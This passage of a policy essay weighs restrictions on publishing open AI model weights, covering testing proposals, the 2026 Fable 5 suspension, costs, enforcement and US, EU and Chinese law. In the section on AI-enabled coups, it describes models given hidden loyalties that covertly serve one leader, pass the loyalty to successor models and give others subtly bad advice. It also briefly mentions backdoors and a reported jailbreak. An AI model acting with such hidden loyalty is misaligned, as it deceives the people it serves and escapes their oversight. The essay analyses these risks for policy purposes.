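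Amodei set out Anthropic's policy in July 2026, after people had accused the company of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) summarises his alternative as three narrower policies: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from authoritarian governments, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover dangers in hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend). He supports industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

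Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* similarly argues that a ban would be a terrible idea, but that publishing the weights should not excuse a company from reducing foreseeable risks. Others object to government approval itself. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, calls Amodei's plan "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he predicts long queues and says China will not adopt the same constraints. Amodei, who wants testing to be global, thinks China might cooperate because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

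Lawfare argues that if officials use unknown standards and obscure rules, a company's relations with the government may matter as much as the safety of its model. Tests before release also miss dangers from models that companies use only internally, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The same test would affect open and hosted models differently, because refusals and monitoring count as protection only while the developer controls the model.

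| What the model could do after retuning | Hosted, with strong safeguards | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing dangerous | Passes | Passes |
| Nothing dangerous unless someone restores knowledge that the developer left out | Passes | Passes if restoring it is difficult enough |
| Something dangerous | Passes | Fails |

Above some level of ability, a sound test would reject almost every open model and accept some hosted ones. A compulsory test would therefore restrict open release above that level. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Sacks, say closer scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules meant for safety protect the largest companies from competition. Anthropic would benefit if its competitors could not publish their best models, but this does not show that those models would be safe.

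A test still differs from a ban because a developer can find a way to pass it. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training. Tse and colleagues describe this work as separating selected abilities into modules during the original training, so that the developer can leave the dangerous ones out of the published model. Researchers have so far shown this only at small scale. If it worked for large models, a developer could publish one that was strong in medicine and programming but had little knowledge of how to make a pathogen. Better defences could also let evaluators accept abilities they would once have rejected.

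Until then, the result depends heavily on whether the regulator or the developer has the burden of proof. If a regulator must show that a model is dangerous before blocking it, some dangerous models will get through. If the developer must show its model is safe, Krueger's view of current tests implies that hardly any highly capable open model could pass, even a harmless one. Amodei does not specify which rule he wants. Özcan and colleagues would ask for credible evidence that the risks are manageable, which puts the burden on the developer. For the strongest models, their tiered system would therefore work much like a restriction until someone finds safeguards that survive retuning.

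## What a restriction would cost

A rule against publishing dangerous models would leave those models with the companies that built them, the governments with authority over those companies, and any users they approve. If this gave a few people too much power, the rule could upset the balance it was meant to protect. It would also burden researchers, defenders and ordinary users, though most of these burdens would be far smaller if the rule covered only the few models past a danger threshold.

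### How closure could help someone seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. They consider AI systems well beyond those of 2025, which would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. A restriction on publishing weights would not take the strongest models away from any of these people.

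Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order or report it. Leaders could escape this check by replacing these people with AI systems that openly obey only them. They could also give AI systems a hidden loyalty, so that the systems appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. A model with a hidden loyalty would look for ways to help whoever it secretly serves, even in situations nobody had planned for, whereas a backdoor makes a model misbehave only on a few chosen inputs.

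Hidden loyalties could spread from one generation of models to the next. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of its researchers with AI systems that obey only the head. The head tells them to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, that model builds it into its successors, and eventually the army buys one of them to control its drones. Davidson and colleagues write that developers can already train a model to deceive its users, but that the deception is basic and easy to discover. The work also takes so much technical effort that coworkers would probably notice, but that protection would weaken if AI systems did the work.

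A restriction would more directly affect exclusive access, in which a few people keep the most powerful models to themselves. Davidson and colleagues argue that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and that head start would matter more if progress sped up. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. In that case, a four-month lead would be like the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

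Open weights keep a leading company's advantage small only if progress is fairly slow. Suppose the company's capability doubles every six months and the best open model is six months behind. The company is twice as strong as people who rely on open weights, and if a restriction put them a year behind, it would be four times as strong. If capability doubled every month, the company would be 64 times as strong without the restriction and 4,096 times as strong with it. The restriction makes the imbalance worse in both cases, but when capability doubles monthly, open weights would offer little protection even without the restriction.

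People also need computing power to use the weights. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a leading company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a system that matched the human brain's efficiency. A newspaper or an opposition party with the same weights might be able to run only a few.

Open weights offer a protection that hosted access does not. An opposition party that asks a hosted model for legal or strategic advice has to trust the company that runs it. If the model had a hidden loyalty to the company's head, it could give the party subtly bad advice and do its best work only for that person. A party with its own copy of a model could examine it, and nobody could secretly change that copy later. But the copy might already contain a hidden loyalty when the party downloaded it.

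### Whether rivals and auditors could prevent it

Supporters of a restriction can reply that closed weights don't have to concentrate power in one company. If several developers have models of similar strength, each can expose the others' misconduct, and independent auditors can inspect them all. Davidson and colleagues partly agree. They consider the danger significantly higher with a single leading project, because no outsider would have the technical ability to audit it and the government would depend on one supplier, but they still find it concerning if there are only a handful of projects.

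Audits work best when they are independent of one another. If each of five auditors has a 50% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, and their results are independent, all five will miss it only about 3% of the time. If they all use the same method, the chance that all five miss it could be close to 50%. Davidson and colleagues therefore want auditors to see a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the code and records from its development. A company could legally give auditors all this without publishing the weights.

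Buying from several suppliers also helps, but may not be enough. If an army bought its autonomous weapons in equal shares from three companies, a hidden loyalty in one company's models would affect a third of the weapons. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Rivals must also remain close in strength. According to Davidson and colleagues, the cost to develop a leading model was growing 2.5-fold a year, or almost a hundredfold in five years. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling by two-thirds each year, so less wealthy developers could often catch up with an older model after a year or two. These trends suggest there will be few leaders and many followers. A restriction would let followers keep training and selling their own models but stop them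 from building directly on the strongest published ones.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning group fast.ai, argued against licences for developing advanced models. Much of his argument also applies to restricting their publication. People with the full model can fine-tune it, study its internal workings and use it to build a better one, whereas customers of a hosted service see only what the company allows. Howard predicted that this advantage would compound until a few groups became more powerful than any state. He expected those shut out to try to steal the weights or to spend about $100 million on training their own.

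That sum would no longer be enough to compete with the leaders. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of a new leading model in the billions of dollars. This strengthens Howard's concern about concentration but weakens his expectation that many organisations would train their own models. It also means few organisations could publish a leading model even if the law allowed it. Most companies with the strongest models already choose to keep the weights private, so a restriction would be responsible only for concentration beyond what those choices cause.

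Howard would instead regulate how people use models, mainly by holding users liable for harm. But liability, like retaliation, deters only people whom the authorities can find and who have something to lose.

Davidson and colleagues would share strategic abilities widely, but give hacking abilities first to people who secure critical systems, and keep military abilities under the supervision of several government bodies. For the most dangerous abilities, they want several trusted parties to have access, including auditors and representatives of different branches of government. Their case against exclusive access is therefore compatible with restricting the publication of some weights, but a ban on publication without this kind of sharing would leave the danger of a coup in place.

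Rivals and auditors are also a weaker check if one government can pressure all of them. In June 2026 the American government limited access to new models from two leading developers within a few weeks.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of its stronger Mythos 5 model with added safeguards. Fable 5 passed questions about subjects such as hacking and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

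The government was concerned about a jailbreak. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon had found what officials described as a way to get Mythos-level abilities out of Fable. Anthropic replied that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Outsiders cannot fully judge this dispute, because the government sent its order in a private letter and Anthropic supplied most of the public details.

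Customers lost the models with almost no notice. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that existing Fable sessions ended with an error and other companies' software could no longer access the model. New sessions ran on Opus 4.8 or another model the customer chose, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. The interruption was serious for anyone who needed the newest model, but most users still had a capable one.

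On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore selected organisations' access to Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access to Fable began to return the next day, 19 days after the order. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future ones. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 Sol first to partners the administration had approved, but it objected to making such a process the long-term default.

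Some critics suspected political motives because Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon for labelling it a supply-chain risk. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that officials could use safety reviews and export controls to discipline companies that displease them. Nobody has shown that this happened in June, but it is hard to tell a safety decision from a political one when the order is private and follows no published standard. A restriction on publishing weights would carry the same risk if officials could apply it at their discretion. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

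### Dependence on another country's models

Foreign governments learned from the order that Washington could cut off their citizens' access to an American model within hours. The Stimson Center, a foreign-policy research organisation, expects some countries to avoid American AI for this reason and probably turn to Chinese models. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the suspension had affected customers in Britain as well as the United States. According to am.ee, he linked the suspension to technological sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on, and pointed to a £1.1 billion British investment in AI chips.

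Suppose a foreign hospital network uses a hosted American model to plan its staffing and read its records. An order like the one in June could stop this work during an epidemic, even if the hospitals had done nothing wrong. A network that ran an open model on its own computers could keep using it after the order. It could lose access to later versions and new chips, but it would have time to find another supplier.

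Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. In a company with staff in several countries, an access rule based on nationality could stop colleagues on the same project from using the same tool.

If only the most dangerous weights were restricted, countries could still fall back on weaker open models. How useful those models were would depend on the threshold for restriction. If it stayed fixed while hosted models improved, the open models would fall another year behind every year. A country might accept a fallback six months behind the best hosted models, but not one five years behind.

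Governments could reduce this dependence without open release by buying from developers in several countries, or by negotiating the right to keep a guarded copy of a foreign model on their own soil. But a small country has little to offer in such negotiations, and even a guarded copy could leak. Dependence also matters for stability, because a country that fears being cut off has a reason to build its own powerful models, which would increase the number of actors who have them.

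### Research and defence

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. To find out how a model represents a lie, for instance, researchers may need to record the numbers inside it as it answers and change them to see whether the answer changes. A hosted service that returns only text doesn't allow this. Researchers can run such experiments on weaker open models, but they would miss any problem that appears only in stronger ones.

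Nobody seems to have measured how much safety research a restriction would prevent. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much people experiment with open models. By August 2025, developers had shared over 38,000 models derived from Mistral's, 140,000 from Meta's Llama and 160,000 from Alibaba's Qwen. These figures don't measure how much people discover, and they include models that people have modified so they no longer refuse requests.

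Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, writes that universities now have essentially no access to the most advanced systems built on their own earlier research. He proposes a shared research centre with its own computing power and access to the leading models. If open release were restricted, such a centre could preserve much of the research by letting a few hundred vetted scientists work with the weights in a secure building. However, it would not help an unknown student with a good idea, and companies or officials might exclude researchers who criticised them.

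Researchers who study a hosted model must also trust that they are studying the model they asked for. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic told most users whenever their questions were passed to Opus 4.8, but it switched users it suspected of distillation without telling them. A researcher comparing thousands of answers could therefore have unknowingly mixed up two models. The Stimson Center reports that, after AI researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June. A downloaded copy stays the same until its user changes it, so other researchers can repeat an experiment years later.

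Defenders can lose access to models when they need them. Hugging Face had to use an open model to analyse the attack on its systems in July because hosted models refused. The June order also cut off the vetted cyber defenders and research partners for whom Anthropic intended Mythos 5. None of them regained access for two weeks, while criminals could keep using open models.

Under a narrow restriction, defenders would still have open models below the threshold and could apply for access to stronger hosted ones. They would be worse off when they needed a stronger model that they could run privately or that nobody could switch off. Stimson Center argues that officials who concentrate on limiting access neglect the repair of vulnerable systems, and notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the main American civilian cyber defence agency. A government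 could restrict weights and pay for repairs as well, so the cut is evidence of poor priorities more than of a harm that any restriction must cause. Stimson Center also concedes that temporarily limiting access to Mythos may have been right.

### Privacy and local use

A company that uses a hosted model has to send information to the provider. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this policy had real drawbacks. The monitoring that makes hosted models safer therefore takes away some of their users' privacy. A lawyer with confidential files or a journalist with a secret source may be unable to accept this, even if the provider is honest.

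AI Frontiers compares a hosting company's promises of confidentiality with the technical protection of running a model yourself. This protection is strongest on the user's own machines. Many people run the largest open models on rented computers, so they must trust the company that owns the computers. For most private work, such as summarising medical notes or searching legal files, a smaller model on a local computer may be good enough. A narrow restriction would leave such models available, while a broad one could remove many of them.

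Local models also work without an internet connection, and communities can adapt them cheaply to their needs. The Stimson Center argues that this is why many poorer countries are adopting open models, particularly Chinese ones. Much of the harm from a broad restriction would fall on these countries, but they would have little say in its terms if the United States and China settled them between themselves.

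### The industry letter and its signatories

On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published a letter urging American policymakers to support open weights. Noqta (2026), a technology site, counted 25 signatories at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, sees the letter as an attempt to prevent restrictions on open weights, and considers the concern about restrictions reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including OpenAI and Google, which joined later, but not Anthropic.

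Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced AI without paying the prices of the leading hosted models for every task. It also claims that open models keep customers from being locked into one supplier and create competition in chips, cloud services and applications. It accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it opposes a ban and warns that a few closed models would be single points of failure. It asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

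Many of the letter's signatories would profit from open release. Nvidia sells chips for running open models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computers that can run them, and start-ups such as Together AI and Fireworks sell access to them. Companies that build products on AI want cheaper models and more suppliers to choose from. Meta wants other developers to build on its models, and Zuckerberg's essays make the same case for wide access as the letter.

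Companies that sell hosted models might benefit from a restriction. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its latest funding round, and it filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public. Free models of similar quality could reduce what its customers will pay. OpenAI's position is mixed, since it sells hosted models but has also published open ones. Fortune (2026) questioned whether the leading companies really wanted Chinese open models to remain available, and reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $26 million to a political group supporting Donald Trump. The donation does not show that OpenAI bought any particular policy, but large companies can afford to try to influence the officials who would write a restriction.

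Because the companies on both sides have interests at stake, evidence from other sources is needed. Some limited evidence on price comes from the British AI institute's hacking tests, in which open models cost less per attempt than Anthropic's Opus 4.5 but were not always as good. Nobody appears to have estimated how much a restriction would raise prices across the economy. Competition between hosted models would limit the increase to some extent.

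### Broad and narrow restrictions

The cost to customers depends on how broad the rule is. Suppose a company would pay $100,000 a month to use a hosted model for everything, and open models cost a tenth as much for the same work. Today's open models can handle 80% of the company's tasks, and a stronger open model that is past the danger threshold could handle 90%.

| Rule | Share of tasks on open models | Monthly bill |
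|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 90% | $19,000 |
| Only models past the threshold | 80% | $28,000 |
| All capable models | 0% | $100,000 |

The narrow rule costs this company $9,000 a month and the broad one $81,000. The narrow rule also reduces privacy less, because most confidential tasks don't require the most capable model.

AI Frontiers warns that even a narrow rule can discourage developers below its threshold. If the threshold is vague, or a developer could be liable for whatever strangers do with its model, a cautious company may not publish a model that is probably legal. A small company with few lawyers would be more easily discouraged than Meta. Clear tests and prompt official answers would discourage fewer developers, but a government unsure where the danger begins may struggle to provide them.

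The article recommends allowing open models by default and restricting them only when there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. That standard is sensible for the broad rule, which would certainly have large drawbacks. However, the article's judgement that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages dates from August 2025, and simulated attacks in 2026 have made it out of date for hacking. The article also accepts that companies may stop publishing leading models because of the expense. To the extent that they would have stopped anyway, a restriction has smaller drawbacks and smaller benefits.

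How much users lose from a restriction also depends on which dangerous capability it targets. If developers can filter out knowledge of pathogens, a restriction aimed at biology would take little from most users, although some scientists would lose a useful tool. Hacking skill is harder to separate from useful skills, so a strict limit on it could keep many of the best general-purpose models out of open release. A narrow restriction would therefore do the least harm in biology, where defenders also gain least from universal access.

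Narrowing the rule does much less to reduce the danger of a coup, because the models past the threshold are the ones most useful for seizing power, and even a narrow restriction would leave them with a few companies and governments. Outside audits, access for several independent institutions and limits on what any one official can order would be needed under either rule, and also without a restriction for as long as the leading companies chose to keep their best models to themselves.

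## Whether a restriction could be enforced

A government can intervene at five points: before a developer publishes a model's weights, when a website offers them for download, when someone rents computers to run the model, when a company sells the chips, and when someone uses the model. It can keep the weights private only at the first point. Intervening at the others can slow some people down, but it affects honest users more than criminals. Whether a restriction succeeds depends mainly on the Chinese government, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open weights.

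### The developer before release

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so a government can usually find out which companies on its territory are doing it. It can require them to give notice before they publish, submit their models for testing and guard the weights against theft, and it can fine those that disobey. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

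A restriction needs a threshold that a company can apply before it publishes a model. Computing power is easy to measure but a rough guide to danger. For example, Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.3's scores on some hacking tests without training a new base model. A threshold based on dangerous abilities fits the purpose better, but evaluators can miss an ability that an attacker later finds.

Thieves and disloyal employees can also defeat the rule by copying a model's weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China (2026). If each takes up half a byte, the weights total 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer them in about three hours. Limiting outgoing data to a hundredth of that speed would lengthen the transfer to 13 days and give security staff a better chance of noticing.

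A company might also move to a country without a restriction, which China has tried to stop. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes how Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and how the Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. Under export rules that China proposed in October 2026, similar sales would need a licence even if the company had moved abroad.

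### Websites and copies

Most people get open weights from a site such as Hugging Face. A government can order a site in its jurisdiction to remove a model, which would stop many casual users from getting it. But a developer can publish without such a site, as the French company Mistral did in December 2023 when it released a model by posting a link to a file-sharing network. Users of the network pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central copy to delete.

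Suppose 2,000 people download a model before a court orders its removal, and 99.9% of them delete it. Two copies remain, and either owner can share the model again under another name. A website can check each upload's digital fingerprint against the banned file's, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Software that looks for similar weights would detect some altered copies, but not one encrypted before upload.

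The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, compares Chinese open models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model is harder to trace than equipment because people adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* gives the example of Anysphere, an American company that built the main model of its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model.

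### Cloud computers and chips

Anyone who downloads a large model still needs hardware to run it. The model runs at normal speed only if its weights fit in the chips' memory. Compressing the weights reduces the number of chips needed, usually with some loss of quality. The table shows the minimum number of chips for a model the size of Kimi K3, assuming each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and rents for $4 an hour.

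| Storage per parameter | Size of the weights | Chips needed to hold them | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 5.6 terabytes | 70 | $280 |
| 1 byte | 2.8 terabytes | 35 | $140 |
| Half a byte | 1.4 terabytes | 18 | $72 |

The chips also need memory for the text they are processing, and Moonshot recommends using at least 64 chips. Few individuals own that much hardware, but a criminal gang, a medium-sized company or a poor state could rent it for $256 an hour. The obstacle is also temporary, because smaller models of similar ability tend to follow within about a year.

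Many people pay a company to run a large open model for them. These companies can check customers' identities, watch for attacks and close accounts, much as the developer of a hosted model can. A government could therefore supervise some use of a newly released model by regulating these companies. But customers could avoid this supervision by choosing a company in another country, or by renting whole machines and running the model privately.

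American rules on cloud computing have a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule in November to stop companies from evading chip controls by renting chips in third countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if a data centre will give companies based in China, Russia or certain other countries access to more than the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

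A limit of that size affects training far more than use. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 calculations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, such a run would take about two years on 750 chips and 25 years on 64. But 64 chips can run the finished model as soon as its developer publishes the weights, and eleven groups of 64 chips would fit under the American limit.

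Chip controls can therefore slow developers who might publish a dangerous model, but they do little about one that is already public. Some restricted chips also get past the controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. The department had itself approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers by May, although none had shipped by then. Z.ai was also on the Entity List and still produced what American government testers called the open model most capable of hacking.

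### Users

A government can also forbid people to use a model, but criminals will ignore the ban. Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. The House Homeland Security Committee describes attacks in late September and October on several of South Korea's largest banks. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Breaking into a bank was already a crime, so a ban on the model would have added little deterrence, and the police would still have had to find the attacker.

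Bans on use can address other dangers. The two House committees recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal systems and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, partly because ordinary tests may miss security flaws in them. Such a ban could protect a power company from a hidden flaw in a model it uses, but not from a criminal who attacks it with the same model.

### American law in December 2026

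American developers do not need general federal permission to publish model weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting the open models then available. It recommended that the government collect evidence about their risks, judge that evidence against agreed thresholds, and be ready to act if the danger grew. This advice was based on the evidence in 2024, before open models could carry out long simulated attacks, so it does not rule out a restriction in 2026.

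In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration introduced an export rule, the Framework for AI Diffusion, that required licences for the weights of some closed models trained with at least 10^26 calculations. Published weights were exempt, as Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points out. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models. Officials never enforced the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, and formally did so in November 2026.

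American export law treats hosted models more strictly than open ones in some respects. The Commerce Department used it in June 2026 to make Anthropic seek a licence before giving foreigners access to two hosted models. The law generally does not apply to software that is already public. It is unsettled whether the department could use a similar order to stop a company from publishing weights.

The administration's programme for testing new models also excludes open ones. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes an executive order of June 2026 under which companies can voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. On 4 August officials told companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US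 tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) adds that the exemption applies "at least for now". The government therefore has no such arrangement for early access to open-weight models, although their developers, unlike those of hosted models, cannot withdraw them after release.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended a flexible system, arguing that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. Technical standards do go out of date quickly, but a rule could let an agency set and update them. A requirement to notify the government before publishing weights wouldn't become obsolete when a new model came out.

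The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred banning specific Chinese models on security grounds to banning all Chinese open weights. The same report claimed that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the industry letter in favour of open weights. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation. He describes a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. Selective bans are less burdensome than a general one, but each applies to a named model, and a user can rename a downloaded copy to evade it.

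*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. A shutdown order would work on a hosted model but not on copies of an open one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models. Officials could use that power before release to stop a developer from publishing weights.

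Other proposals have different aims. Just Security describes a 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would ban exporting AI models, including open ones, to China or importing them from there. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) reports on legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Lau and colleagues write that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, which would expand reporting of safety incidents. Bills that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse, and Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will then set the agenda.

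State laws do not prohibit open release. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it lets them publish model weights. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 after strong opposition from supporters of open models.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. It exempts open-source models from some duties, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

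The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2025 American rule. The largest Chinese training runs, at roughly 2 × 10^25 calculations, fall between the two thresholds. Developers of models with systemic risk have to test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not pose such a risk.

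These duties do not ban open release, but a developer that cannot reduce a risk in any other way may have to withhold the weights. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would remove the developer's own download page but would not delete copies people had already downloaded. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it could have difficulty collecting from a company with no European offices or assets.

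A developer may also exclude Europe from its licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, denied rights to people and companies based in the EU, but anyone elsewhere could download the model and pass on a copy. A European rule can influence global companies that want European customers, but it can't keep a model out of Europe if its developer publishes it somewhere else.

### When one country acts alone

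A ban on publishing a model delays public access only until a company that is free to publish releases an equally capable one. Suppose companies in countries A, B and C plan to publish equally capable models in January, May and October. If only A forbids publication, the public waits until May. If A and B both forbid it, the public waits until October. If only C forbids it, the public still gets A's model in January.

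A restriction also makes publication more profitable for companies it does not cover. If American companies stopped releasing free models, start-ups and universities would have more reason to build on foreign ones, which would improve those models and attract more users to them. Just Security argues that American controls would damage the country's leadership in open models while doing little about foreign risks. That is a strong objection to a national rule, but it does not apply to a rule that binds all the leading developers.

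In late 2026, a Chinese restriction would limit attackers more than an American one, because they would have to use older Chinese weights or the best American and European ones. But the effect would shrink if Meta or another company then published weights as good as the restricted Chinese ones.

### China's choice

Chinese companies have good reasons to release their models' weights. ChinaTalk argues that doing so has won them trust, recognition and users around the world, though it has reduced their revenue. Foreign customers who run the models themselves also use their own chips, which helps developers who are short of chips. A release can also bring considerable publicity. Within a day of its debut in July, Kimi K3 replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular ranking of coding models.

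The Chinese government has its own reasons to support open release. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes a State Council directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described how cheap exports could create lasting dependence on Chinese technology. The committee wants to limit Chinese models in the United States, and its account gives less weight to ordinary commercial motives. But it also reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Companies that have already won many customers may have less reason to keep giving away their best models.

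On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), exporting a model's weights or other core technology would require a licence if the model was trained with at least 10^26 calculations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten for certain capabilities. The public could comment until 15 November, and the final list had not appeared by the 20th.

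ChinaTalk found that no published Chinese model had reached the first threshold. Only four had passed the second, including Kimi K3 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. A developer can avoid that threshold by building a slightly smaller model. The top-ten condition is harder to avoid but vague, because the draft names no official ranking and counts measures as different as safety and how often people use a model. The condition could apply to a popular model with no dangerous skills.

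The draft's apparent restriction on open weights has two large exceptions: AI technology that is already public is exempt, and open-sourcing can qualify for automatic licences. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the commerce ministry as saying that such exports could go ahead once the company had registered them. A temporary registration requirement took effect immediately. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* quotes a state broadcaster's news account, which announced within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then released their technology openly.

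For now, the system does more to inform officials about releases than to prevent them. But Beijing could easily use it to restrict releases later, by making approval for the most capable models discretionary instead of automatic. ChinaTalk also notes that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to rush to release large models before the rules become final. Any government that announced a restriction months in advance would create the same incentive.

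The draft is stricter about hacking. It would prohibit exporting certain AI technologies that create malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence systems or core government networks, and automatic licences would not apply to them. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model with strong hacking capabilities. That uncertainty may help explain why Alibaba withheld its flagship model's weights in November and why other companies reduced their models' offensive capabilities. The draft would also ban exporting certain methods for making pathogens more dangerous, though this part concerns laboratory techniques, not chatbots.

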